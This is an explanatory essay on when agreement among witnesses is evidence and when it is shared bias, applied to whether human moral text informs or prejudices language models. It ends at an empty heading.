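# Shared evidence or shared bias: what agreement among witnesses shows, and whether human moral text informs language models or prejudices them

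## Why witnesses agree, and how language models come to moral verdicts

When several witnesses agree, that is usually a reason to believe them. How strong a reason depends on why they agree. Courts and historians have to ask whether each source had access to the facts or all of them relied on one earlier report, and probability theory gives this question an exact form. The same question now arises about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Models from different companies often give the same answer to a moral question, and they learned from much the same human writing. That writing may have passed on moral knowledge or human prejudice.

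In December 2010 someone stabbed Aaron Scheerhoorn to death outside a Houston nightclub. Six eyewitnesses identified Lydell Grant as the attacker at his trial two years later, though one would say only that Grant "looked like" him. The jury convicted Grant. According to the Innocence Project of Texas in *Lydell Grant*, its lawyers began reviewing the case in 2018, and a new analysis of the DNA from under Scheerhoorn's fingernails found no trace of Grant. The sample contained an unidentified profile that resembled Jermarico Carter's, and Carter then confessed. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals (2021) set aside Grant's conviction on the ground of actual innocence.

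### Four causal stories

Suppose six villagers all say that Tom broke into the shop. They could have come to agree in at least four ways.

Each villager may have seen the burglar from a different window. In that case, the burglary caused each of the six verdicts, and nothing else connects them. If somebody else had done it, each villager would probably have named somebody else.

Perhaps, though, nobody saw the burglary, and all six villagers looked at the same footprint under the shop window. The arrows now run from the deed to the footprint, and from the footprint to the six verdicts. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) draw this network in *Independent Opinions?*, their study of when many opinions are better than one, and describe evidence such as fingerprints as a trace that the facts leave behind. The verdicts still depend on who did it, but only through the footprint, so all six villagers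 will be wrong if the burglar wore Tom's boots.

The villagers may instead be repeating what one woman told them in the pub. The arrows then run from the deed to her, and from her to everyone else. If she watched the burglar climb out, six people repeating her story are about as good as one eyewitness. If she made it up, there is no arrow from the deed to her, and the six verdicts have nothing to do with the burglary. The same holds for what Dietrich and Spiekermann call an opinion leader. When most people follow one person blindly, the majority is no wiser than that person.

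Finally, all six may dislike Tom. The arrows to their verdicts then start from the dislike and none comes from the deed, so the villagers would have named him no matter who broke in. *Independent Opinions?* also gives a gentler example, sunny weather, which makes every juror see more good in the defendant and so inclines them all to acquit.

Real cases mix these histories. The witnesses in Houston had seen at least part of the attack, so the crime did have some influence on their verdicts. But the police showed them Grant's photograph because a member of the bar staff had seen a man who looked like the attacker and noted his license plate number. If Grant did look like the attacker, the resemblance alone drew every witness towards his picture, whether or not he was guilty. Some of the witnesses also influenced one another. Andrew Vu, one of the bouncers, later said he had told the police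 that he did not see the attacker among the photographs. They told him to look again, because three other people had already picked the man out. Vu picked Grant, and afterwards went along with his co-workers, who were all sure. The six verdicts therefore had fewer than six separate connections to the crime.

### Common causes, and what is left once they are known

A *common cause* influences two or more witnesses and makes their verdicts tend to agree. The burglary is one when everybody sees it. *Shared evidence* is a common cause that depends on the truth. The footprint is shared evidence, and so is the rumour if its first teller saw something. *Shared bias* is a common cause that pushes verdicts one way whatever the truth is. Two witnesses make a *shared error* when they give the same wrong answer, whether because of misleading evidence or bias.

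The line between evidence and bias is less sharp than these definitions suggest. Dislike of Tom would carry some information if the villagers disliked him for his earlier burglaries. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a similar murder case, in which the jurors learn that the defendant had bought cyanide. The purchase made the murder easier and was not caused by it, but it is still good evidence because people who buy cyanide are more likely than others to poison someone. So "depends on the truth" has to mean a statistical dependence, regardless of the direction of causation.

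Witnesses are *independent given the truth* if, once the truth is known, one witness's verdict gives no further information about another's. Plain independence is the wrong requirement, because competent witnesses agree as a result of the same truth influencing them all. Suppose we already know that Tom is innocent. If the villagers watched from separate windows, one villager's mistake gives no reason to expect the next to make it. If they all studied the footprint, one villager naming Tom suggests that the print looks like his, so the next will probably name him too. Independence given the truth fails here even though the footprint is genuine evidence, so its failure does not prove bias.

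The philosopher Hans Reichenbach stated the general rule behind this in *The Direction of Time*, which came out after his death, in 1956. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) sets it out. Suppose two events A and B happen together more often than they would by chance, so that P(A and B) is greater than P(A) × P(B). Then one of them causes the other, or they have an earlier common cause C. In the second case, holding C fixed removes the correlation:

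P(A and B, given C) = P(A, given C) × P(B, given C)

The same equation holds given that C is absent.

Reichenbach's example is a travelling theatre company whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. Suppose the food is bad one night in ten, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after bad food and 0.1 otherwise. Each is then ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were unrelated, both would be ill on about 2.9% of nights, but the true figure is 7.3%. On nights with bad food, both are ill 64% of the time, which is 0.8 × 0.8, as independence predicts. Once we know whether the food was bad, learning that he is ill doesn't change the probability that she is.

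The rule works only when the *full* set of common causes is held fixed. If the villagers saw the burglar and also dislike Tom, their testimony will still be correlated after the truth is fixed, because of the dislike. The rule also needs witnesses who do not influence each other directly, which Vu's account rules out for Houston. Whether the principle holds everywhere is disputed. Quantum physics supplies apparent exceptions, and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright imagined a factory process that yields a chemical only 80% of the time, but always with a pollutant. The process is their common cause, yet holding it fixed leaves the two correlated. Clark Glymour replied that no such factory exists. For ordinary witnesses, the principle is a reasonable working assumption.

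It lets us infer a further cause from leftover correlation, but not what sort of cause it is. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, give the example of two doctors who reach the same diagnosis. They may have read the same test results, talked to each other, or trained in the same way. Each of these can produce the same agreement in this case, but they predict different things in other circumstances, such as when the test is faulty. Common training, which language models also have, is hard to classify because it makes both doctors reliable if the school was good and unreliable if it was bad.

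### How a language model comes to moral verdicts

A language model begins as a large network of adjustable numbers that encode no views about anything. In *pretraining*, the first stage, it learns to predict a very large body of text, one small piece at a time, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make its predictions more accurate. *Moral text*, meaning writing in which people judge, argue about or describe right and wrong, appears throughout that text in scripture, court judgments, advice columns, novels and forum arguments. A network that can accurately predict how a passage about a broken promise continues has picked up something about how people judge broken promises.

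Little of what language models say about moral questions looks copied. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, traced more than 26,000 moral answers back to training text and found a word-for-word overlap of only about 3%. That does not rule out close paraphrase, but it suggests that models mostly learn a pattern of judging from the text.

Some of the pattern is present after pretraining alone. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared seven pretrained models with the finished versions of the same models. In all seven pretrained models, the internal activity associated with each of five moral concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) was already distinguishable from that associated with mere social convention. Later training strengthened some of these distinctions and weakened others, and the changes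 varied between model families. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing verdicts, rather than internal distinctions. It drew moral labels from pretrained models without human supervision, and on a benchmark of moral judgements these labels matched or beat those of every supervised method in the comparison. The benchmark used human opinion as its standard, so the result concerns how well models absorb what people think.

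*Post-training* is later training on chosen answers and ratings, and it shapes how the model replies. The model usually starts by imitating example answers. It then trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and often goes through reinforcement learning, in which it produces answers and gets higher scores for better ones. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), following the recipe of the open model Olmo 3, used 2.1 million example answers and 150,000 pairs. Much of that data is chat, mathematics and practice in following instructions. The stages and their order vary among the models in *Represented but misread* (2026). The open model Apertus 1.5 goes through reinforcement learning before the preference pairs, OLMo 2 goes through it after them, and one version of OLMo 3 skips the example answers.

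Moral judgement enters this stage through the people who write and rate the answers, and sometimes through written rules. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) lists the methods used to train several leading models. Claude's training includes Constitutional AI, in which a model assesses answers against a list of written principles. Gemini's training uses AI feedback in place of human ratings. Post-training may also affect a model's conduct more than its opinions. According to *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), post-training methods differ in whether the finished model acts on its own moral judgement when it has an incentive not to.

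The third route is *distillation*, training one model on another model's outputs. It can start before post-training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). About 3% of these tokens come from reasoning and instruction data that the paper labels synthetic, which generally means that other models wrote it or helped write it.

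The pretraining text is a common cause of the verdicts of every model that learned from it. Similar post-training is like the two doctors' shared schooling, and distillation is like Vu listening to his co-workers.

### The question and three answers

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave 500 short moral cases to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2. Pairs of models gave the same verdict 91.2% of the time on average, compared with 88.1% for human annotators. The models also resembled each other more than the humans did in the principles they cited, as one would expect of witnesses with a common source.

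Models agree less on harder cases. Five newer models in Madur's study agreed unanimously on 79 of 100 scenarios, but hardly better than chance on the other 21. Part of that contrast arises because Madur sorted the scenarios by the models' own answers, but most of the 21 are cases that moral philosophers also dispute. One older model, Qwen 2.5, agreed only weakly with all the others in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models assign fault in everyday conflicts. There is still a good deal of agreement to explain, but less than a single overall figure would suggest.

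What it could be evidence of depends on whether *moral realism* is true, which philosophers dispute. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Its opponents hold that no moral claims are true, or that moral claims are true only because of what people think, feel or agree on.

On one view, human moral text is a common cause that gives language models evidence about right and wrong. People have noticed real features of right and wrong, in suffering and betrayal for example, and have written down what they noticed. Moral truth would then shape human experience, which shapes the text, which shapes the models, so the text plays the same role as the footprint.

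Another answer is that the text is prejudice. It records the customs and interests of the people who wrote it, and would read much the same if the moral truth were different. A moral realist can accept this answer, since there may be moral facts that the text fails to reflect. Someone who thinks no moral claims are true almost has to accept it, because on that view there is no moral truth for the text to depend on.

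The remaining answer is that the text is part of what makes moral claims true. If right and wrong depend on what people have come to accept through argument, then the writing in which they argued helps determine what is right and wrong, and an arrow runs from the text to the truth as well as to the models. The cyanide purchase had arrows in the same two directions, but its link to the truth was causal, since buying poison makes a murder easier but is not part of what a murder is. Dietrich and Spiekermann explicitly exclude views on which people's opinions determine which opinion is correct, so their analysis of independent witnesses does not apply to this answer as it stands.

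## How much agreement is worth under each kind of common cause

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave the first exact answer in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter has the same chance of being right, between one half and one, and the votes are independent given the truth. By Condorcet's jury theorem, a larger group is then more likely to have a correct majority, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time in a group of three, about 75% in a group of 11 and about 98% in a group of 101.

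Condorcet's theorem depends on voters making their errors independently. If one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely, the mistaken voters in a large group are very unlikely to outnumber the others. Real voters seldom meet that condition. *Jury theorems*, which tests Condorcet's premises against more realistic ones, concludes that in almost all real applications, even huge groups are fallible.

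### Four kinds of independence

Dietrich and Spiekermann distinguish four things people may mean by independent opinions. These meanings differ in what we hold fixed before asking whether one opinion still carries information about another.

*Unconditional independence* holds nothing fixed. Competent witnesses normally violate it, but unusual cases can satisfy it. Suppose two suspects will meet if and only if both leave home at noon, and a different intelligence agent watches each one. Each agent predicts whether they will meet from what one suspect does, so the two predictions are unrelated. Fixing the truth about the meeting would connect them. If we know that there was no meeting and that the first suspect left home, we can infer that the second stayed in.

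Condorcet's condition is *independence given the truth*. In its diagram, an arrow runs from the truth to each opinion, and nothing else connects the opinions. Sunny weather and a shared footprint both break this condition. Sunny weather adds a second arrow to each juror's opinion, alongside the one from the truth. When the jurors share a footprint as evidence, the only path from the truth to their opinions runs through that footprint.

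The third condition is *independence given the common causes*. It requires the opinions to be independent once we fix the weather, the footprint and anything else that influences more than one of them. Dietrich and Spiekermann consider this the easiest condition to justify, since it holds whenever the opinions do not influence each other. But the condition cannot always help show that crowds are wise, because the truth may not be among the common causes. In their cyanide case, for example, the murder does not directly influence the jurors' opinions.

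They therefore propose *independence given the problem*, which requires opinions to be independent once the truth and all the common causes are held fixed. This fails if the opinions help to bring about the truth, as when predictions of a bank run cause one. Where it holds, it supports a more modest jury theorem. Each voter has a probability p, above one half, of being right on an easy problem. On a hard problem, where the evidence is usually misleading, that probability is 1 − p. As the group grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the proportion of problems that are easy. If 70% of problems are easy, a huge group is right about 70% of the time, because its majority is almost always right on the easy problems and almost always wrong on the hard ones.

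Larger groups still do better than smaller ones in this model if most problems are easy. That result assumes that each person is exactly as likely to be wrong on a hard problem as to be right on an easy one. Suppose instead that 60% of problems are easy, and that each person is right on 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones. One person alone is then right 70% of the time, while a huge crowd is right only 60% of the time.

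### Many readers of one body of evidence

Dietrich and List (2004) prove a jury theorem for the footprint diagram in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. Their jurors all see the same evidence and interpret it separately. The ideal reading of any body of evidence is the verdict that the best possible interpreter would reach without already knowing the truth. Each juror has a better than even chance of matching that reading.

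As the jury grows, its majority becomes almost certain to match the ideal reading of the evidence, so its chance of being right approaches only the chance that this reading is right. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene and the evidence therefore points to guilt, adding jurors won't correct the mistake.

The same ceiling applies when we infer guilt from a verdict. Suppose the prior odds of guilt are even, and the evidence points to the correct verdict in 90% of cases, for guilty and innocent defendants alike. Then even a unanimous vote to convict by a jury of ten million can't raise the probability of guilt above 90%, so a court that required 95% could never convict.

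Earlier models of dependent voters had no such ceiling. According to Dietrich and List, those models made votes correlated by adding opinion leaders or schools of thought, but each vote kept its direct connection to the truth. If the correlation was not too high, the majority's probability of being right still approached certainty, though more slowly. So the worth of agreement depends both on how correlated the witnesses are and on whether they have any access to the truth apart from what they share. Language models that learned about morality only from human text would be like the jurors in the same courtroom. Their agreement would be good evidence of what a competent reader takes from the text, but it could give us no more evidence about right and wrong than the text itself does.

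### A worked example

In practice we rarely know whether witnesses share a source. Suppose that the prior odds on some claim p are even and that n witnesses all assert it. With probability c = 0.1 they are all repeating one source, which is right with probability s. Otherwise they are independent given the truth, and each is right with probability r = 0.8. The odds in favour of p are then

[cs + (1 − c)rⁿ] / [c(1 − s) + (1 − c)(1 − r)ⁿ]

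The top line is the probability that everyone asserts p if p is true, either because the shared source got it right or because n independent witnesses all did. The bottom line is the probability that everyone asserts p if p is false.

| Odds for p, to 1 | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 20 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly independent (c = 0) | 4 | 256 | 1,024 | about 1 million | about 1.1 trillion | none |
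| Possible shared evidence (s = 0.8) | 4.0 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 8.8 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Possible shared bias (s = 0.5) | 3.3 | 8.1 | 6.9 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Possible misleading source (s = 0.2) | 2.8 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

Five witnesses who are certainly independent give odds of 1,024 to 1. A one-in-ten chance that they share a source reduces the odds to 18.5 to 1, even though the source is as reliable as any of the witnesses. As the number of witnesses grows, the odds approach s/(1 − s), the odds the source would give on its own, where s is the probability that it is right. Many independent witnesses are very unlikely to all be right, while witnesses who share a source always agree, so with enough witnesses a shared source becomes the more likely explanation of their agreement.

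The chance c of a shared source affects how quickly the odds approach the limit. If c is 1% and s is 0.8, five witnesses still give odds of about 143 to 1, but the limit remains 4 to 1. If c is 100%, the odds are 4 to 1 however many witnesses there are. For language models, c is closer to 100%, since we know their training texts overlap heavily, although how far their errors coincide has to be measured.

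The three lower rows use the same formula and differ only in s, so shared evidence and shared bias are points on one scale. At s = 0.99, the shared source is almost always right, and the limit is 99 to 1. At s = 0.5, the source has no connection with the truth, and unanimous agreement among a very large number of witnesses should not change our confidence in the claim. Below 0.5, the source is wrong more often than right, and agreement among enough witnesses counts *against* the claim.

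The formula changes slightly when the prejudice is known to run in one direction. If the villagers' dislike of Tom would make them all name him whether or not he broke in, the shared-source term is c on both lines. Five accusers then give odds of 3.9 to 1, compared with 6.9 to 1 for a source that picks an answer at random, and the odds again approach 1 to 1 as more accusers are added.

The value of s can also differ from question to question. Village gossip may be right nine times in ten about which neighbours have quarrelled, but no better than chance about strangers. Whether gossip is evidence or prejudice then depends on what it is about. Using an average s would make us trust it too much about strangers and too little about quarrels. Human moral text could vary in the same way, with a high s on cruelty, for example, and a low one on the treatment of outsiders.

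### When unanimity is suspicious

In the three lower rows of the table, the odds rise at first and then fall. They fall because additional agreement raises the probability of a common source. That probability starts at 10% and reaches 25% after five unanimous witnesses, 51% after ten and 91% after twenty.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses this effect in several settings. In one, a Roman pot is equally likely to come from Britain or Italy, and a test for a trace element in British clay is right 70% of the time. But 1% of pots come from workshops that added the element themselves, and these test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. The first few positive results make a British origin more likely. After five, the probability starts to fall, because a long run of positives is more typical of a contaminated pot, and it eventually returns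 to 50%, the limit for s = 0.5. If 80% of the contaminated pots were British, it would settle at 80%, the limit for s = 0.8.

In a third version of the example, which corresponds to the jurors in sunny weather, the test still works a little on contaminated pots. As results accumulate, the probability falls towards 50% and then climbs back towards certainty. A shared bias permanently limits what agreement can show only if it stops the witnesses' reports from depending on the truth at all.

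Gunn and colleagues apply the same reasoning to police line-ups, using error rates from an experiment in which eyewitnesses picked out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They suppose that 1% of line-ups are so biased that witnesses choose the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% after three unanimous identifications and falls to about 82% after six, the number in the Houston case. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

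The 1% and the 90% are assumptions, and the model treats every line-up as either fair or badly biased. Gunn and colleagues acknowledge that the result would depend heavily on how common slighter biases are. They also see an early recognition of the effect in the Talmud, which records that the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, had to acquit a defendant whom all its judges found guilty. Their model gives that rule a statistical justification, but the rule may have had a different purpose. The Talmud explains it by saying that sentence must wait until the next day, in the hope of finding new points for the defence.

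Unanimity is suspicious only when we would have expected independent witnesses to disagree. Twenty people can all say that a traffic light was red without having talked to each other. If each witness in the worked example were right 99% of the time, twenty unanimous witnesses would raise the probability of a common source only from 10% to 12%. Similarly, if Madur's moral scenarios were easy, the fact that five language models agreed on most of them is weak evidence of a common source.

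### What a follower adds

Philosophers have argued about the extreme case, in which one person adopts another's opinion. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who has to choose between two experts and is tempted to count their supporters. One of the experts may be a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Goldman argues that these followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion, even though each is exactly as reliable as the guru.

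The argument compares two probabilities. Suppose we already know that the guru, X, believes some hypothesis H, and we then learn that Y believes it too. The odds on H change by the factor

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

A blind follower of someone who believes H will believe H whether or not it is true. The probability of the follower's belief is therefore 1 in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds on H don't change. The same holds for every further follower, and for people who pass on a rumour without checking it.

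*When experts disagree* (2006) rejects the general principle behind this, that opinions which are not independent add nothing, and maintains that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey gave a different argument against the principle in 2013, which Barnett explains in *Belief Dependence* with the example of a logic exam. Anna, Beth and Chad are equally good at logic. Anna gives one answer to a problem and Beth gives the opposite one, which Chad copies. Lackey argues that Chad's agreement is worth something if he used his own judgement in relying on Beth, either by checking her working or by satisfying himself that she was reliable. If he would have copied any answer, he was irrational and so was not the others' equal, and we can disregard him for that reason without any special rule about dependence.

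Barnett replies with a case in which everyone is rational. Millions of people judge the sex of a chicken by the way it struts, and Dawn judges it by the way it moves its head. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. If the millions say that a chicken is male and Dawn says that it is female, it is equally likely to be either. The millions' verdicts together carry no more weight than Dawn's, even though the millions are as rational as she is and need never have met. This case fits language models better than the guru case does, because models that learned the same way of judging can reach the same verdict without copying one another.

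On Barnett's account, an opinion adds nothing if we could have been certain in advance that it would match one we already had. This explains why Lackey is right about the careful copyist. Suppose that Beth is right five times in six and that Chad catches half of her mistakes. Chad always agrees with Beth when she is right and only half the time when she is wrong, so Goldman's factor is 2. His agreement raises our confidence in Beth's answer from 83% to 91%. If he had worked independently and been as reliable as Beth, the factor would have been 5 and our confidence would have risen to 96%.

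A follower's agreement can be unpredictable and still be worthless. Barnett also imagines that Chad rolls a die, copies Beth on one to five, and writes the opposite on a six. We can't be sure he will agree with Beth, but his agreement adds no evidence because the die is no more likely to show a six when she is wrong. For his agreement to count, he must be less likely to go along with her when she is wrong than when she is right. Similarly, a language model's verdict adds something to the human text it learned from only if the model is less likely to repeat a judgement from that text when the judgement is wrong.

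### Witnesses with no credibility of their own

The philosophers C. I. Lewis and Laurence BonJour disagreed about whether agreement can support a claim when no single witness's report would. Lewis held in 1946 that agreement between relatively unreliable witnesses can be powerful evidence, but only if each has at least a little credibility to begin with. In 1985 BonJour denied that witnesses need any initial credibility. He argued that enough agreement among independent witnesses leaves truth-telling as "the only available explanation of their agreement" (quoted in Poston 2021, *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*).

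Probability theory supports Lewis, given BonJour's own condition that the witnesses are independent. If a witness has no credibility, their assertion of A leaves the probability of A unchanged. The witness must be as likely to assert A when it is false as when it is true, so the report multiplies the odds on A by 1. If the witnesses are independent given whether A is true, we multiply their factors. The product is still 1, so their agreement also leaves the probability of A unchanged. Michael Huemer proved this for two witnesses in 1997, and others extended it to any number.

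Roche's *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification* describes a crime with ten equally likely suspects, in which twenty witnesses who have not colluded all name Smith. If none of the witnesses has any credibility, the probability that Smith did it remains 10%, even though it seems unlikely that they would all pick the same person by accident.

The intuition probably comes from imagining witnesses who are as likely to tell the truth as to lie. With ten suspects, such witnesses are quite credible, because a liar has nine wrong names to choose from. If one of them names Smith, the probability that Smith is guilty rises from 10% to 50%, and if a second does too, it rises to 90%. A witness with no credibility is nine times as likely to lie as to tell the truth. As more of these witnesses agree, it becomes less likely that they all told the same lie, but also less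 likely that they all told the truth. Both probabilities fall at the same rate, so the probability that Smith is guilty stays at 10%.

Poston defends BonJour by replacing the probabilistic model with ECHO, the philosopher Paul Thagard's model, which scores sets of beliefs by how well they explain one another. Given one report from an unknown witness, ECHO gives the same score to the hypotheses that the witness is truthful and that the witness is misleading. When several reports agree, the hypothesis that the witnesses are truthful scores higher. This is a different account of what makes a belief reasonable, and it does not refute the theorem. It is also little help when the witnesses share a source, because truth-telling is then no longer the only available explanation of their agreement.

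The theorem implies that if no author's moral judgement on its own made a moral claim any more likely to be true, a million such judgements together wouldn't either, so long as the authors were independent given the truth. Anyone who treats moral text as evidence therefore has to explain where its initial credibility comes from.

### When dependence helps

Dependent evidence can be stronger than independent evidence. Pilditch and colleagues discuss a result by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, who showed that when the reliability of measuring devices is in doubt, two positive results from one device can support a hypothesis more than one positive result from each of two devices.

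Suppose a device has a 20% chance of working perfectly. Otherwise it produces noise, and comes out positive a quarter of the time whether or not the hypothesis is true. A single positive result doubles the odds on the hypothesis. Positive results from two separate devices multiply the odds by four, and two from the same device multiply them by five. The second positive from the same device supports the hypothesis and also suggests that the device is working, since noise would probably not have produced two positives.

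The advantage disappears if a faulty device gives positive results more often, and if it does so half the time, two devices are better than one. More seriously, the argument assumes that a faulty device is erratic. A device that always read too high would give results as consistently as one that worked. Consistent moral verdicts can therefore show that a language model is not answering at random, but prejudice would also make its verdicts consistent.

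Another kind of dependence makes agreement worth more. Barnett supposes that Beth and Chad each answer five out of six questions correctly but have complementary skills, so they never get the same question wrong. Their errors are dependent, because one person's mistake guarantees that the other is right. When they agree, they are certain to be correct. Agreement between witnesses with different weaknesses can therefore be worth more than agreement between independent ones, but witnesses who learned from the same teacher are likely to share weaknesses.

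### Why verdicts alone cannot reveal s

The value of agreement depends on s, but in the worked example we can't estimate s from the witnesses' answers. Suppose the same witnesses answer thousands of questions, each with two possible answers that are equally likely to be true. The number of unanimous verdicts would be good evidence of how often the witnesses share a source. But a source that is right 80% of the time and one that is right 50% of the time would both give each answer equally often, so every pattern of agreement and disagreement would have the same frequency in both cases.

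If we knew, for example, that 90% of the claims were true, we could learn something about s, because a good source would then endorse most of them. But that knowledge would have to come from outside the verdicts. For moral questions, we would already need to know how many of the claims are true.

Researchers who use language models to grade the work of other models have met the same problem. Model judges often favour long or elaborate answers, so developers try to estimate this bias and subtract it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that comparisons between answers can't supply the estimate. Leaving aside the order in which the judge sees the answers, their model is

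log-odds that the judge prefers A to B = (quality of A − quality of B) + b × (elaboration of A − elaboration of B)

Here b is the strength of the bias. Adding an amount d to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtracting d from b leaves every comparison unchanged. A judge biased toward elaborate answers will therefore produce the same verdicts as a fair judge of answers that really are better when elaborate. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of comparisons by real model judges. Every value of b fitted the data equally well, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

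Statistical software will still report a value for b, but that value depends on a prior assumption, usually that elaborate answers are on average no better than plain ones. Xu and colleagues found that correcting for bias in this way improved the rankings on one benchmark, LLMBar, and made them worse on two others, SummEval and Nectar. The correction helps only while the true correlation between quality and elaboration is low enough. Separating quality from elaboration requires evidence beyond the comparisons, such as answers of known quality or the same content written at two lengths.

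The same problem arises in moral judgment, with conformity to custom in place of elaboration. Suppose models consistently prefer conduct that respects custom. Such conduct may be better, or the models may have picked up a bias toward custom from their training text. A statistical analysis of their verdicts could find the hidden factor that makes them agree, but we could not tell from the verdicts alone whether that factor is truth or bias.

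Outside information solves the problem only if it is free of the same bias. Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, studies panels of model judges alongside "anchors", which are reference scores from an external source such as human raters. With at least two judges and two anchors, the method can estimate how far the anchors share the judges' errors, if a single common error accounts for all of them. But Sunkavalli proves that an additional bias affecting every judge and every anchor equally cannot be distinguished from quality. The proof is algebraic, and the method has not yet been validly applied to real data, because both real panels that Sunkavalli tried failed a preliminary check of its assumptions. If human raters provide the anchors for models that learned from human writing, a prejudice that affects raters and models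 equally would be counted as quality.

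## The case that human moral text is shared evidence

We cannot judge how reliable human moral text is from the verdicts of a model trained on it, so the case for treating that text as shared evidence has to start with the people who wrote it. They can often tell right from wrong. They also make mistakes, but not all the same ones, and a model that learns from all of them keeps mainly what they have in common. This argument is a reconstruction. Several of its parts have defenders, but none of the philosophers discussed below argues for the whole.

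Seth Lazar, a philosopher whose laboratory tests language models, comes closest to making this case in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* He thinks that models pick up some deep moral understanding just by learning to predict internet text, and that current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person. He also asks why they would learn good moral reasoning from training data that contain so much bad reasoning. Lazar does not assume that moral dilemmas have objectively right answers, so he can call models competent without saying that they track a moral truth.

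### What the text contains besides verdicts

Part of the answer to Lazar's question is that moral text records much more than what people approved of. In a diary, a plantation owner might defend the sale of a child and mention that the mother screamed all night. The owner's verdict is wrong, but a reader can believe the report and use it as evidence against the verdict. Victims describe what injury and humiliation are like. Neighbours and historians describe what a practice led to. People argue, others object, and some retract what they said. A model that learned from all this could in principle be right where most of its authors were wrong, just as a detective can solve a case from the statements of witnesses who all suspect the wrong man.

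Retractions are especially useful when they go against the author's interests. If a slave trader comes to condemn the trade, self-interest does not explain the change of mind. But people have also talked themselves into cruel beliefs against their own interests, so retractions support the view only if people who learn more tend to change their minds in the same direction.

There is a little evidence that models learn reasoning from the text as well as verdicts. When Farid and colleagues traced moral answers back to training text, most of the matching passages were in the models' intermediate reasoning rather than their final decisions. But models can learn prejudiced arguments as easily as good ones.

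A report of suffering counts against a practice only if suffering matters morally, and no report can establish that on its own. The view therefore needs some moral starting points that people generally get right. In *Moral Knowledge*, the philosopher Sarah McGrath observes that "slavery is unjust" seems obvious to many people now but would have seemed obviously false to countless people who fully understood it. Phillips (2020), reviewing the book, replies that claims about reasons are better candidates for starting points, such as the claim that if an action causes pain, that is a reason not to do it. It would be harder to show that large numbers of people once found that obviously false. If Phillips is right, moral text should be most reliable about which considerations count for or against an action, and less reliable about what someone should do all things considered.

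### How a model can outperform the people it learned from

Even if every author reasons badly some of the time, a model that imitates them all may judge better than any of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with chess in *Transcendence*, training small language models on written records of human games from the website Lichess. The training data contained only moves and results, not the rules. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those rated up to 1300, and a third from those rated up to 1500.

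Suppose ten players face the same position. Four find the best move, and the other six each make a different blunder. A model that predicts them perfectly gives the best move a probability of 40% and each blunder 10%. If it picks moves at random with these probabilities, it plays only as well as the average of the ten. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a model can never beat the best player it learned from. But whoever runs the model can lower its *temperature*, a setting that makes likely moves more likely and unlikely ones less likely. At a temperature of one half, the probability of the best move rises from 40% to 73%, and near zero the model plays it every time. Lowering the temperature in effect takes a vote among the players, in which the best move gets four votes and each blunder gets one.

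With the temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think its training games lacked variety, and they found that in common positions the moves of the 1500 group did differ less from player to player. On their account, a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but the same is not true of a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated one. The improvement also varied by position. In one set of games, the low temperature raised the model's chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, and by more than five in some positions, where it presumably avoided a serious blunder.

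In the moral version of this argument, different people have different lapses. One person makes excuses for his children and another for her employer, and a model that learned from both would keep the standard they apply when they aren't making these excuses. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert. By analogy, averaging might give a model the judgement of a sensible person on a good day, but no insight that people in general lack.

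A model can learn the right answer even when most of the writers it learns from are wrong. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a large set of fictional facts and simulated experts who each got some of them right and the rest wrong at random. A model trained on 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts still answered more than 80% of questions correctly. There are many possible wrong answers about a fictional person's birthplace, so the right answer can be the most common one even if few experts give it. Many moral questions are less favourable. If the only possible answers are "wrong" and "acceptable", everyone who is mistaken gives the same answer, and that answer becomes the most common once more than half the writers are mistaken.

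### Errors that everyone shares

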